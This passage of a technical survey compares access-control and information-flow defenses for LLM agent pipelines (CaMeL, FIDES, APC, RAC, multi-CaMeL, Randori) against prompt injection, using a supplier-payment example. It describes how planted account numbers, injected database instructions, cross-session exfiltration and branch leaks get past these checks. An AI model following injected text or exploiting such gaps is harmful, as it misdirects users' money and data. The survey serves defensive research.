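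Ji and colleagues demonstrated an attack like version B on CaMeL, a defense in which one model plans the tool calls from the user's request alone and a separate model processes untrusted text. A homeowner asked the system to give their daughter access to the front door, using an ID from a recent message. An attacker had added a different ID to the message. CaMeL made the planned calls in the planned order, reading the message and then granting access, but it gave access to the attacker. The attacker's ID was returned in a result, as the account number is in version B, and the homeowner had permission for both steps.

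A service could require the account number to come from the supplier register or directly from the user. This would stop version B, but it would create extra work whenever the company takes on a new supplier. The restriction could be part of a token or a separate filter on arguments, such as the one Mellafe Zuvic proposes. Either way, the protection comes from a trusted source for the account number, not from the agents' permissions.

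Darapaneni and colleagues propose labeling messages between agents with their origin and keeping the label when an agent summarizes the content. They note that neither MCP nor Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, provides such a label, so each company would have to add its own. If the account number kept its label, the payment service could detect that the number came from an email, even though the reader was no longer in the chain.

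## Does restricting an agent by its whole history leave it able to work?

Under the strict history-based rule, everything that has run limits the current rights. This rule stops the payment with the planted account number in version B, which neither the chain check nor the token check can do. It also stops the harmless payment in version C, and would leave many agent pipelines unable to finish ordinary tasks. Two systems from 2026 avoid much of this problem by using a narrower history. The Agentic Principal Chain records the types of action agents have taken in a session. Runtime Authorization Consistency checking records which earlier step supplied the input to each tool call.

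### Specialists with no rights in common

If we treat each agent in the supplier payment as a piece of code with its own static rights, Abadi and Fournet's rule changes the current rights as follows.

| Step | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator starts | Read mail, read register, pay | Read mail, read register, pay |
| Reader agent runs | Read mail | Read mail |
| Reader agent returns | Read mail | Read mail |
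| Orchestrator looks up the supplier | Step not needed | **Refused** |
| Payment agent tries to pay | **Refused** | **Refused** |

The pipeline in version C fails before it reaches the payment, because the orchestrator can no longer read the supplier register.

Changing the order of the agents does not help here, though making the harmless call last can help in a Java program with this problem. The two agents have no rights in common, so whichever runs second can do nothing. If the payment agent ran first, the current rights would fall to reading the register and paying, and the reader agent could not then read the mail.

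History-based access control restricts agents more than it restricted Java programs. Java's own libraries usually had every permission, so calling them did not reduce the current rights. A well-designed pipeline gives each specialist agent only the permissions it needs, so nearly every delegation takes some rights away from the rest of the task, and the pipeline stops sooner the more carefully a company has divided its permissions.

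Version C would work if the two agents ran in parallel. Under Abadi and Fournet's rule for threads, each agent would start with a copy of the orchestrator's rights, and the rights would be intersected only when the results were combined. The orchestrator could look up the supplier, start both agents, and receive both results, although it would then have no rights left for further work. In version B, the payment agent has to wait for the account number, so the orchestrator must take in the reader's result first and loses the right to pay. Running the agents in parallel distinguishes the payment in version C from the one in version B only if the agents share nothing else while they run. Abadi and Fournet advise caution with memory that several threads can change, and agents often share a memory store.

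### One untrusted page

Abadi and Fournet's rule limits a program to the rights shared by all the code that has run. It doesn't count text, but text also steers an agent, so a strict rule for agents would have to count the sources of that text too. Whoever wrote a web page has no rights in the company's systems, so an agent that opened one page to check a phone number would lose all its rights there. It would be unable to send mail or make a payment for the rest of the session, because the page would remain in its context.

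Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, measured how a slightly milder rule affects an agent's ability to complete tasks. Their basic agent has one label for its whole conversation, which changes permanently from trusted to untrusted when any untrusted text enters. After that, the agent may not make consequential tool calls such as bank transfers. They tested this with GPT-4o on AgentDojo, which has 97 user tasks in four simulated environments. The rule reduced the number of successful attacks from 152 to zero. The table shows the percentage of tasks the agent completed when nobody was attacking it.

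| Environment | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| Banking | 98.8 | 37.5 |
| Slack (workplace chat) | 93.3 | 20.0 |
| Workspace (mail, calendar and files) | 75.0 | 37.0 |
| Travel | 70.0 | 73.0 |

The policy did not hurt the travel tasks, because many of them use tools that it allows even after the agent has read untrusted data, as long as no confidential data leaks. Many banking tasks require the agent to read a file and follow its instructions, but reading the file rules out most further actions, including scheduling a payment. An agent can also lose its rights by accident. In one Slack task, a more refined version of the agent asked for a list of channels even though the user had already named the channel, and the list made the agent's context untrusted.

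These losses depend partly on the labels. Costa and colleagues treated a type of data as untrusted everywhere if any attack in the benchmark used it, so the text of every email was untrusted. A company that labeled mail from its own staff as trusted would lose less. GPT-4o is also an old model, and a newer one might avoid needless reading, though it would still have to read whatever the task requires.

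An agent also cannot regain its rights by reading something more reliable. Kravchenko, Liventsev and colleagues (2026) prove this in *APPA* for labels that always take the lowest trust level of anything read so far, a rule they say "permanently strands" later work. Their system lets the agent make a temporary copy of itself to read untrusted material. The copy returns an answer in a fixed form and is then discarded. The original agent never sees the material, so it keeps its rights. They acknowledge that a compromised copy can still return a false answer in the permitted form. In version B, a planted account number would have the same form as a genuine one.

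The loss can spread further when the harness condenses a long context. Shah and Kathrotia point out that if a summary takes the lowest trust level of its inputs, a single untrusted item makes the whole summary untrusted. They suggest summarizing trusted and untrusted material separately, or replacing old tool results with placeholders instead of rewriting them.

A rule of this kind assumes that everything a model reads affects what it writes. *Sightline* (Xu, Li et al., 2026) examined calls to language models in open-source programs and found that 12 to 14 percent of the inputs had no visible effect on the output, so the assumption holds for most inputs but not all.

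### The Agentic Principal Chain

In August 2026, *Bounded Agents* proposed the Agentic Principal Chain (APC), a set of checks that a gateway outside the model applies to every tool call. Each agent has a scope with four parts:

*S* = (*R*, *A*, *D*, *X*)

Here *R* is the set of resources the agent may use, *A* the types of action it may take, *D* the classes of data it may handle, and *X* the combinations of action types that nobody may carry out in one session. An action type is a broad category such as "read" or "send outside the company", and the configuration assigns each tool to one. Two scopes combine as follows:

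*S*₁ ⊓ *S*₂ = (*R*₁ ∩ *R*₂, *A*₁ ∩ *A*₂, *D*₁ ∩ *D*₂, *X*₁ ∪ *X*₂)

When an agent delegates a task, the gateway combines its scope with the scope of the receiving agent's role:

*S*(*pᵢ*) = *S*(*pᵢ*₋₁) ⊓ *S*_role(*pᵢ*)

The first three parts have the same effect as the chain check. Prohibitions accumulate, so a sub-agent cannot drop one it received. The narrower scope applies only to the sub-agent, and the orchestrator still has its own scope when the sub-agent returns. The orchestrator is therefore still allowed to make payments after calling the reader agent, which the strict rule would forbid.

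APC keeps a record of the types of action that agents have taken during the session. Suppose *X* contains the pair "read confidential data" and "send outside the company". Once any agent has done one of these, the gateway refuses the other for the rest of the session. This is history in the sense used by Edjlali and colleagues, whose Deeds system could let a program read local files or use the network, but not both. APC does not take into account how trustworthy the agents or their sources were.

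#### Two theorems

The first theorem concerns an agent's "blast radius", meaning the resources it could damage. The company gives each resource *r* a damage score between 0 and 1. Each agent has a ceiling, *β*_max, and the gateway keeps a running total of how much of the budget the chain has already used, *β*_consumed. The agent can reach a resource only if the resource is in its scope and

blast(*r*) ≤ *β*_max − *β*_consumed.

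The theorem states that an agent can never reach a resource that its predecessor could not. This holds because scopes only narrow, ceilings never rise, and each agent starts with at least its predecessor's usage already counted against its ceiling. The proof also assumes that a resource has the same score for every agent in the chain.

By default, the ceiling shrinks to 70 percent of its previous value at each delegation. If the user starts with a ceiling of 1, the orchestrator has 0.7, its sub-agent 0.49 and the next sub-agent about 0.34. A shared team document has a score of 0.40 in the paper's examples, so the first sub-agent may open it and the second may not, whatever the task requires. If opening the document uses up 0.40 of the first sub-agent's budget, the remaining 0.09 is too little even for a calendar entry with a score of 0.14. The budget is another form of history that can stop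 legitimate work. The theorem does not require the 70 percent factor and holds even if a company never narrows access, but then every agent can reach as much as the first.

The second theorem covers outcomes that require at least one particular pair of action types. If *X* contains such a pair for every outcome the company wants to prevent, no sequence of permitted actions can produce any of those outcomes. This is because the gateway refuses the second action of a pair when the first is already in the record. The paper proves a similar result for ordered sequences of three or more action types. Forbidding such a sequence stops an agent that reads a document, copies it into a file and then sends the file to a colleague, even if no two of those steps form a forbidden pair.

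The theorem assumes that the list of forbidden pairs is complete, that the list stays fixed during the session, and that the gateway decides on one request at a time. The last assumption matters when sub-agents run in parallel. If one asks to read a confidential file while another asks to send an email, and the gateway checks both requests before recording either, it will allow both. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes the same problem with spending limits. A user wants one item, the agent delegates the purchase to two others with a limit of one item each, and together they buy two. The system has to check the shared limit and reserve part of it in one indivisible step.

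The theorem relies heavily on the assumption that the list is complete. On InjecAgent, a benchmark of attacks through injected text, the full list blocked all 544 attempts to steal data. Removing one pair let 39.9 percent of the attempts succeed. The lists were short, with three to nine pairs and at most eight longer sequences for each area of work.

#### A test with a compromised model

The results of many agent security tests depend on whether the model falls for the attack. *Bounded Agents* avoids this by inserting the attacker's tool call directly into the agent's run, just after the first legitimate call. The test covered 609 combinations of a user task and an attack from AgentDojo. The table shows the percentage of attacks that succeeded.

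| Attack | Without APC | With APC |
|---|---|---|
| Exfiltration: sending data or money out | 75–100, depending on the attack | 0 |
| Destruction: deleting files or emails, or removing users | 38.6 | 4.0 |
| Manipulation: changing records, such as calendar entries or scheduled payments | 90.5 | 12.1 |

The session history was mainly responsible for the first result. The reductions in destruction and manipulation came mainly from a different check, which compares each action with a task description that the user's side supplies before the session starts.

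Eighteen attacks succeeded despite APC. In 14 of them, the attacker's action was the same type as one the user's task needed, such as creating a calendar entry. In the other four, the agent deleted a file after reading something, a sequence the list did not forbid. Forbidding it would have stopped those four attacks but could have blocked legitimate deletions in any session that involved reading.

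An attack that needs only one permitted action contains no forbidden combination of actions to detect. InjecAgent also contains 510 attacks that cause harm directly, and 60.4 percent of these still succeeded. The compromised-model test is also limited because it always inserts the attack at the same point, while a real attacker could spread the steps over a long session or adapt to refusals.

#### What it costs

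A separate test measured how often an agent using Claude Sonnet 4.6 still completed the user's task, over 949 combinations of task and attack. In the strict setting, the gateway refused every action that required human approval. In the interactive setting, a simulated person approved these actions when nothing else was wrong with them. The figures are percentages of tasks completed.

| Environment | Without APC | Strict | Interactive |
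|---|---|---|---|
| Workspace | 96.2 | 81.5 | 86.7 |
| Banking | 68.8 | 50.0 | 58.8 |
| Travel | 59.8 | 55.7 | 60.0 |
| Slack | 73.0 | 56.5 | 60.0 |

Overall, completion fell by 13.9 percentage points in the strict setting and 8.6 in the interactive one. Most of the losses that Costa and colleagues found were much larger, but the models, policies and conditions differed too much for a direct comparison. The drops in completion also reflect all of APC's checks together, so they do not show how much is due to the session history alone.

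The paper also compares APC with Progent, which checks individual tool calls and their arguments against rules. With handwritten rules, Progent also stopped every attack. Agents using it completed 59.7 percent of tasks in banking and 88.5 percent in the workspace, about the same as the 58.8 and 86.7 percent they completed with APC in the interactive setting. On these tasks, tracking the session's history had no measurable advantage over good rules for single calls.

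APC cannot distinguish the two supplier payments. The gateway refuses both version B and version C if the company forbids reading mail and paying in the same session, and allows both if the company permits the combination. An exception lifts the prohibition on a pair of actions when the user's declared task explicitly includes both types. This would allow version C, where the user asks for a count of messages and a payment. But the task in version B also involves reading mail and paying, so the exception would also allow the payment to the planted account number. *Bounded Agents* leaves the checking of individual arguments, such as account numbers, to other tools.

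The record of actions lasts for only one session, so an agent regains its full scope in each new session. This prevents a permanent loss of rights, but it also lets attackers get around the prohibition. One of the paper's test attacks read confidential data in one session and sent it out in another, and the gateway allowed both steps.

### Runtime Authorization Consistency checking

Runtime Authorization Consistency checking (RAC) narrows an agent's rights along the path that data takes from one tool call to the next. Zhang, Lee and colleagues published it in September 2026, in *Runtime Authorization Consistency Checking for MCP-based Agentic Workflows*, to deal with what they call authorization drift, in which each step is permitted by itself but the sequence goes beyond what the user authorized. In their example, Alice asks an assistant to find free times in her calendar. The assistant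 reads the calendar, searches her email for background, notices a conflict and sends a message to reschedule a meeting. It has standing access to all of these tools, but Alice authorized it only to look at the calendar.

RAC starts from a grant for the session, which specifies the permitted resources, actions and purposes, along with conditions such as "do not contact others". Something else has to supply this grant, because RAC does not work it out from the user's request. When the agent proposes a tool call, the harness does the following:

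1. It applies the ordinary access control for that tool.
2. It checks that every resource in the call comes from the grant or from the verified output of an earlier step.
3. It finds the accepted step that produced the call's input and loads the "basis" stored with it, meaning the authority that remained after that step. A call that starts directly from the grant uses the grant as its basis.
4. It refuses the call if its action, resources, purpose or any other condition goes beyond that basis.

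If the harness accepts the call, it stores a new basis for later steps that use the output. For resources, purposes and actions, the rule is

*B*_new = *B*_inherited ∩ *P*,

where *P* is a profile that describes what later steps may do with this output. Conditions can likewise only become stricter. If nobody has written a profile, the basis stays the same. A refused call leaves no basis behind, so later steps cannot rely on it. The harness identifies outputs by their hashes and ignores the model's own account of where an input came from.

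In Alice's case, the calendar search output supports only the task of working out when she is free. The email search goes beyond that task, so the harness blocks it before the assistant can write any message.

RAC is closer to Abadi and Fournet's sense of history than APC is, because a set of rights passes from step to step and can only shrink. It avoids most of the strict rule's over-restriction by letting a step inherit rights only from the step that supplied its input. It also intersects those rights with a profile for that particular output, instead of with the static rights of the agent that produced it.

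Zhang and colleagues did not test payments, so RAC's treatment of the two versions has to be inferred from its rules. In version C, the account number and amount come from the supplier register, so the unread-message count should not affect the payment. In version B, the account number comes from the reader agent's output. RAC would refuse that payment if the profile for mail did not include paying. It would also refuse if the company had registered bank accounts as resources, because an account that appears only in the text of an email has no verified origin. RAC could therefore distinguish the two payments, but only with suitable profiles and resource definitions. The same settings would also block a payment to a genuine new supplier whose account number arrived by email.

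RAC tracks the recorded inputs to a call, but an email can influence an agent without supplying any of them. For example, it might lead the orchestrator to pay a registered supplier earlier than the user wanted. The account number and amount would still come from the register, so RAC would probably allow the payment if the grant covered it. The strict rule would block the payment because the reader agent had run.

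#### Three tests

Zhang and colleagues built TraceBench, a set of 1,248 workflows, of which 240 should continue and 1,008 should be blocked. They then compared RAC with simpler checks.

| Check | Missed, out of 1,008 |
|---|---|
| RAC | 0 |
| List of approved tools plus history of resources | 509 |
| History of resources | 624 |
| List of approved tools | 789 |
| Check at the start of the workflow only | 841 |
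| No check | 1,008 |

The "history of resources" check allows a step to use anything in the original grant or anything that earlier accepted steps used. It detects a new resource but not a change of purpose or a forged source. RAC's perfect score is weak evidence of security because the correct answers came from the rules RAC enforces. The score shows that the program implements its specification, and the other rows show how much of that specification the simpler checks leave out.

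The second test is more informative. A language model given no information about RAC wrote 300 workflows from task descriptions and lists of tools. The test counted only the 898 decisions whose correct answer was clear from the tool calls, including 293 that should have been blocked. An early refusal can prevent later steps, so each check reached a different number of those 293. RAC blocked 207 of the 223 it reached, or 92.8 percent. The strongest simpler check blocked 163 of 237, or 68.8 percent.

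Most of RAC's 16 misses involved references to earlier notes whose trustworthiness was not fully recorded. RAC is supposed to refuse a call when that information is missing. Zhang and colleagues attribute the misses to the software that converted the generated plans into test cases, but a company connecting RAC to its own tools would need to write similar software.

None of the checks refused a legitimate step in this test. That is encouraging, but the test excluded the ambiguous cases, where mistakes are most likely. It also counted individual decisions, so the result cannot be compared with APC's figures for completed tasks.

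In a third test, RAC controlled access to a real MCP file server. It made the expected decision on all 29 steps in a set of prepared plans and blocked nine before they reached the server. Without RAC, five of the steps made unwanted changes to files. One plan was allowed to read and summarize a project file, but then tried to write the result to a shared outgoing folder.

#### Steps that combine several sources

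RAC's main restriction is that each step may inherit from only one earlier step, so the prototype refuses any call that uses outputs from two, even when the agent had permission to obtain both. Zhang and colleagues give the example of a summary that combines two separately authorized reports. Much office work combines sources in this way. For example, a payment may take the amount from an emailed invoice and the account number from the supplier register. RAC wrongly refused nothing in the second test, so that test presumably contained no legitimate step that RAC detected as combining sources.

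One repair would be to follow Abadi and Fournet's rule for joining threads and intersect the two bases. For the payment, this would bring back the original problem. If the profile for mail does not include paying, neither does the intersection, so the harness would refuse the payment even though the account number came from the register. Zhang and colleagues leave merging bases to future work, but they specify that it should keep the origins of the resources separate. The harness would then have to judge the payment's amount and account number each by its own source.

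## Can a system check only the data that influenced a tool call?

Information-based access control refuses an operation only if code without the permission helped cause it or shaped the data it uses. A Java runtime can track that influence because it executes every step of the program. But any text in an LLM's context may affect anything the model writes, so CaMeL, FIDES and later systems for agents keep untrusted text away from the model that chooses the tool calls. They can refuse the payment to a planted account in version B and allow the legitimate one in version C, but only if the company also has a rule about where account numbers may come from.

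### Rights attached to values

In 2007, Pistoia and colleagues proposed that every value in a program should carry a label, which is a set of permissions. The runtime computes the labels as follows:

- A value written in the code gets the static rights of that code.
- A value computed from two others gets the intersection of their labels.
- When code stores a value, the runtime intersects the value's label with that code's static rights.

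A label therefore contains a permission only if all the code that influenced the value has that permission. The labels come from the existing table of static rights, so nobody has to write a second policy.

When a library checks a permission, the runtime first searches the stack as usual, stopping when it finds a grant. It then checks the label of every value that the protected operation reads. The stack search is still needed because some operations, such as shutting down the program, use no values that could carry a label.

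Two short programs show how the three methods differ. In both, the main program may write to any file and a helper has no permissions. In the file-name program, the helper returns the name "passwords.txt" and the main program opens that file for writing. In the harmless-method program, described earlier, the helper only prints a message before the main program opens a file named in its own code.

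| | File-name program | Harmless-method program |
|---|---|---|
| Callers on the stack at the check | Main program, system library | Main program, system library |
| Other code that has run | Helper | Helper |
| Does the file name's label include "write"? | No | Yes |
| Stack inspection | Allow | Allow |
| History-based access control | Refuse | Refuse |
| Information-based access control | **Refuse** | **Allow** |

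In the first program, the file name starts with an empty label because the helper wrote it. The label stays empty when the main program stores the name, since an intersection cannot add a permission. The operation also reads a setting for whether to add to the file or replace it. That setting comes from the system library and passes the check, but the operation is refused because every value it reads must have the permission, and the file name does not.

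### Influence through a branch

Code can influence a value without supplying it. Suppose the main program sets a file name to "log.txt" and changes it to "passwords.txt" if the helper returns "yes". The helper's return value determines which name is used, even though the main program supplied both. The runtime therefore keeps a label for the current point in the program. When the program enters a branch, the runtime intersects this label with the label of the branch's condition and applies the result to every value stored inside the branch.

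If the helper answers "no", the program skips an assignment and the name remains "log.txt", so the helper has still influenced the name. Pistoia and colleagues handle this by also reducing the labels of any variables that the other branch could have changed. The runtime cannot identify those variables by monitoring the branch that runs, so a separate analysis of the program has to list them.

With these rules they proved a form of noninterference, meaning that untrusted inputs do not affect trusted results. Suppose a program runs twice on inputs that differ only in values whose labels lack a certain permission. If both runs finish and the result passes the check for that permission in both, the two results are the same. The proof is for a small language without objects in memory. It does not cover runs that fail or never finish, so an untrusted value can still affect whether the program completes.

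Pistoia and colleagues had built only the part of the design that detects untrusted values used inside privileged code. They proposed two ways to build the rest. One would analyze the whole program before it runs, which would find every violation but could also raise false alarms. The other would track labels while the program runs and use the advance analysis only for branches not taken. They reported no measurements of how either would affect real programs.

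### The label on a model's output

Inside a language model there are no separate assignments to follow. If its context contains texts with the labels *L*₁ to *L*ₙ, the only safe label for its output is

*L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ … ∩ *L*ₙ.

So while an email from outside the company remains in the context, every output has an empty label, and the information-based check refuses everything the strict history rule would refuse. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls this effect label explosion: all data ends up with the same label, so tracking no longer distinguishes anything. This is why the basic agent that Costa and colleagues tested failed most of its banking and Slack tasks.

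In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) varied the number of agents, their types and the connections between them in a simulator. Some designs lost less useful work than others, but none of these choices could fully prevent the loss.

A system could instead try to identify which texts influenced an output. *Ghost in the Agent* (2026) distinguishes explicit influence, where part of a text reappears in the output, from implicit influence, where a text affects a decision without reappearing. An account number copied from an email is an explicit influence and fairly easy to find. The early payment to a registered supplier, which RAC would probably allow, involves implicit influence.

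Costa and colleagues describe a method by Siddiqui and others that identifies the messages that influenced a response, then regenerates the response from those messages alone. The new response cannot copy anything from the omitted messages, but those messages may still affect which ones are omitted, so an attacker could try to influence that choice.

The other approach is to keep untrusted text out of the context in which the model makes decisions. This separation has to be in place before the agent reads any such text. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (Dongol, 2026) shows why with an agent that can give up its tool for sending messages. If the agent reads an email and then a secret before giving up the tool, an injected instruction in the email can send the secret while the tool is still available. If it gives up the tool after reading the email but before reading the secret,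 the instruction can still send anything private already in the agent's memory. The paper considers injected instructions that make one tool call, and the agent is safe against all of them only if it gives up the tool before reading the email. But then it cannot reply to the email, even if the user asked it to.

### CaMeL fixes the plan first

Debenedetti and colleagues introduced CaMeL in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025). It divides the agent's work between two models and an interpreter, the software that runs the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the steps:

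1. The planning model receives only the user's request and trusted information such as tool descriptions. It writes a Python program that specifies the tool calls.
2. The interpreter runs the program and stores each tool's result in a variable. The planning model does not see the contents.
3. If the task requires understanding a text, for example to summarize it, the interpreter passes the text to a quarantined model. That model returns a value and cannot call tools.
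4. The interpreter tracks which values each new value depends on. Before each tool call, it checks the arguments against a security policy.

According to *CaMeLoT* (2026), each value has two kinds of label. "Sources" records where the value came from, and the system uses "Readers" to control who may receive it. For example, the description of a calendar event may be trusted if the user wrote it and untrusted if someone else did.

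The planning model has read only trusted text, so the plan itself can keep a trusted label. An injected email can change the values of the plan's variables and affect which of its branches runs, but it cannot add a tool call to the plan.

The drawback is that the plan has to anticipate whatever the tools might return. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) adapts CaMeL to agents that operate a desktop computer. These agents' plans averaged 41.1 tool calls and 39.7 branches, compared with 4.9 and 3.7 for CaMeL's plans on AgentDojo. In tests by Peters-Gill and colleagues, most of the CaMeL agents' failures on legitimate tasks happened because the agent had committed to a plan before seeing the data.

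### FIDES hides text from the planner

Costa and colleagues designed FIDES to let the model plan one step at a time:

1. When a tool returns a result, the system compares the label of each part with the label of the model's context.
2. It shows the model any part that would not change the context's label. It stores the rest in variables and shows only their names.
3. The model can pass a variable to another tool, have a quarantined model answer a question about it, or open it. Opening it gives the model's context the variable's label.
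4. Before a tool call, the system checks the label of the decision to make the call and the label of each argument.

The last step resembles the two checks in information-based access control, except that it checks the label on the decision instead of searching the stack. For a tool that sends messages, the policy can require the decision to send and the recipient to be trusted but allow untrusted text in the message.

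Sometimes the model needs information from a hidden text before it can continue. For example, a user might ask it to check three emails for a meeting request and create a calendar event if there is one. FIDES can restrict the quarantined model's answer to "yes" or "no". A policy may then allow this answer into the planning context, because an attacker who controls an email can influence only one bit.

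FIDES stopped every attack in AgentDojo with its policies on, but 21 attacks succeeded with them off because the model could open a variable and continue. Using GPT-4o, FIDES completed 52.5 percent of the banking tasks and 47.6 percent of the Slack tasks, compared with 37.5 and 20 percent for the basic agent under the same policies. On travel tasks, FIDES completed 41 percent and the basic agent 73 percent, largely because GPT-4o had trouble using the variables. With OpenAI's o1, a stronger reasoning model, FIDES completed 68 percent of the travel tasks.

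The benefit of hiding text also depends on the task. The agent must see some data before it can choose its next tool call in about 43 percent of the banking and Slack tasks, but in only 5 percent of the workspace tasks and 10 percent of the travel tasks.

FIDES restricts where confidential content can go but does not guarantee noninterference, because someone who sees which tools the agent calls may still infer something about that content. Costa and colleagues consider full noninterference too restrictive, because once the agent had called a tool that might read a secret, it could hardly use any tool with publicly visible effects.

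Dongol gives the example of an assistant that is supposed to share its user's free times with anyone who requests a meeting. Noninterference would forbid this because the reply depends on private data. Dongol instead compares the agent with an imaginary one that has the same plan and restrictions but never obeys instructions in untrusted text. The real agent is secure if it leaks only what the imaginary one would also leak. This standard covers only leaks, and extending it to payments would not help with version B, where the email need not contain any instruction.

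### Labels lost at a branch

*The LLMbda Calculus* (Garby, Gordon and Sands, 2026) shows that CaMeL's interpreter does not account for the branch not taken. In the paper's example, a program uses a secret bank balance to decide whether to change a variable. If the program skips the change, the variable keeps its public label, although its value now reveals that the balance is above a certain amount. Pistoia and colleagues addressed this problem by reducing the labels of variables in the branch not taken.

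CaMeL also retries failed plans in a loop that runs outside the interpreter that tracks labels. Whether an attempt fails can depend on a secret, so repeated attempts can reveal the secret one bit at a time.

Later systems track branches more strictly. *SPA* (2026) checks the whole plan before running it and gives every step inside a branch or loop the label of the condition that controls it. Garby and colleagues designed a small programming language for agents, LLMbda, and proved noninterference for every program in it, including agents that write and run their own code. Because a model's answers vary from run to run, noninterference here means that changing untrusted input cannot change the probability of any trusted result, except by affecting whether the program finishes. They machine-checked the proofs in Lean.

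### Labels lost between agents

Running CaMeL inside each agent does not protect the whole pipeline. Peters-Gill and colleagues built a pipeline with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent, each with its own CaMeL. The user asked it to summarize job applicants' details and send the summary to a colleague on Slack. An attacker had planted an instruction in the database.

The first two agents handled the planted text as data, and their plans did not change. The orchestrator's program then put the summary into its request to the notification agent. That agent's planning model treats such a request as coming from its user, so it read the attacker's instruction and added a step that emailed the applicants' details to the attacker.

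Under mild assumptions, they proved that any hierarchy of two or more such agents is vulnerable for at least some user requests if one of its tools returns untrusted data. Their fix, multi-CaMeL, splits each delegation into a message and a set of variables. Only the message reaches the receiving agent's planning model. The interpreter must reject any message that depends on a tool's output, and it keeps the labels on the variables when they pass to the next agent. The current version has the same flaw with branches as CaMeL, so it could miss some of these dependencies. It also assumes that each agent receives instructions from a single parent agent. Agents that share a memory store or message one another freely would need further rules.

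Labels also have to persist in storage. *Flowsh* (2026) tracks the files and network data that an agent's shell commands read. It also labels files, and those labels stay in force for later commands and sessions, so an agent cannot remove a restriction by saving data and reopening it.

### Security and completed tasks in 2026

Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, using five models and 949 attacked tasks per model in each setup. On average, 12.9 percent of attacks succeeded without CaMeL, 0.2 percent with CaMeL in each agent, and none with multi-CaMeL. Without CaMeL, the results varied widely by model, with 36.1 percent of attacks succeeding against GPT-4.1 and none against GPT-5.5.

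On AssetOpsBench, a set of industrial maintenance tasks, putting CaMeL in each agent reduced the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and multi-CaMeL reduced it by another 3.2. For the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5, the losses were 13.4 and 0.85 points.

All of these tests used CaMeL without any policy on tool call arguments, so they measure the effect of protecting the plan but not the effect of also checking the data.

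Garby and colleagues measured that drawback on AgentDojo's banking tasks by comparing CaMeL with Randori, an agent written in their language, which always enforces its policies. Randori first practices its plan in an artificial environment, so it can correct errors without reading real untrusted data. Its plan may also contain endorsements, explicit steps that relabel untrusted data as trusted. The table shows the percentage of tasks completed without an attack.

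| System | GPT-5.2 | MiMo-v2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| CaMeL, policies off | 66.7 | 70.8 |
| CaMeL, policies on | 37.5 | 37.5 |
| Randori | 75.0 | 64.6 |
| Randori without endorsements | Not reported | 54.2 |

Each figure comes from only 16 tasks run three times, so differences of about ten points could be due to chance. In a larger set of attacked runs with GPT-5.2, Randori again completed more tasks than CaMeL with its policies on (65 percent versus 30 percent). But Randori enforces only some of CaMeL's policies, which may explain part of its advantage.

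Across three models, only two of 1,296 attacks succeeded against Randori. CaMeL was almost as secure with its policies off: one of 240 attacks succeeded with GPT-5.2. AgentDojo's attacks plant instructions to perform some action, and a fixed plan blocks most of these without examining the arguments. The benchmark therefore provides little evidence about an attack like version B, which needs only a false piece of data.

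Some of the lost work comes from models that plan without information about what the policies will block. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) presents Prudentia, a planner that takes the policies into account. Under the same policies, it completed more tasks than earlier agents on AgentDojo and another benchmark, and relied less on human approval.

### The two supplier payments

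None of these papers tested the supplier payments, so the verdicts below are inferences from how the systems work. The first row assumes that a payment requires a trusted context.

| How the pipeline works | Version B | Version C |
|---|---|---|
| The orchestrator's model reads the reader's result before ordering the payment | Refuse | Refuse |
| Fixed plan, with no rule about the account number's source | Allow | Allow |
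| Fixed plan, and the account number must come from the user or the supplier register | **Refuse** | **Allow** |
| The same, but the plan endorses the account number from the email | Allow | Allow |

Peters-Gill and colleagues measured no successful attacks in the setup in the second row. In version B, the plan is to get the account number from the reader and pay that account. Multi-CaMeL would pass the number to the payment agent as a variable, and the payment agent would follow the plan correctly and pay the attacker.

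The third row matches what noninterference requires. Replacing every email in the inbox would send the payment in version B to a different account but would not change the payment in version C.

The endorsement in the fourth row could realistically happen. Garby and colleagues give the example of a user who asks an agent to find a friend's payment details on the friend's website and send 50 dollars. The agent can't complete the task unless untrusted data can determine where the money goes. For the same reason, a planning model asked to pay a supplier's latest invoice could endorse the account number before anyone knows what the email contains.

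Even under the third row, version C goes through only under certain conditions:

- **The unread-message count stays out of the planning context.** The orchestrator can fix its plan before the reader runs, or the system can keep the count in a variable. It could also accept the count in a restricted form, such as a choice from a short list.
- **The payment does not depend on the mail.** If the user asks to pay only when no message disputes the bill, the payment takes on the label of that condition. *SPA* would then refuse it if its policy requires payments to depend only on trusted data.
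- **The order and the account number reach the payment agent separately.** The order has to arrive as a trusted message, and the number has to keep its label from the register.
- **The register's entries are trustworthy.** If an agent copied an account number from an email into the register last week and the system dropped the label, a payment that looks like version C would go to the attacker.

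## What goes wrong when code or agents may raise their own permissions?

A system that checks every caller in a chain needs exceptions, because trusted code sometimes has to do things its caller is not allowed to do. For example, a library may need to write to its log when called by an applet that has no access to files. Operating systems relied on such exceptions before Java did. Wallach and colleagues point out that in Unix, only a program with extra rights can edit the password file. These exceptions are dangerous because the caller may influence what the trusted code does with its extra rights. Agent systems make similar exceptions when they use one credential for every user or ask a person to approve an action.

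### The log file

Pistoia and colleagues' log-file class, described earlier, shows how an exception can fail. The class has permission to write to any file, while the client program that uses it has no permissions. One of the class's methods opens the log, `C:\log.txt`, inside a `doPrivileged` block, but takes the file name from a variable that any code can change.

When the client changes the name to that of the password file and calls the method, the file library checks for permission to write to that file:

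| Frame, newest first | Result |
|---|---|
| File library | Has permission, no grant, continue |
| Log-file class | Has permission and a grant, **allow** |
| Client | Not examined |

The method overwrites the passwords. In the earlier plug-in attacks, the untrusted code had already returned, but here the client stays on the stack throughout, and the stack search stops just before reaching it. `readVersion` made the same kind of grant safely because its file name is hard-coded.

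The attack would have failed if the policy had let the class write only to `C:\log.txt`, because the search would have failed at the second frame. A .NET version of the class could also have prevented the attack by asserting only the right to write to `C:\log.txt`. Unlike an ordinary `doPrivileged`, .NET's `Assert` covers only the permissions that the programmer lists, so the search for the right to write to the password file would continue to the client and fail. This would not help if the programmer built the asserted permission from the same variable.

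### Why developers add grants

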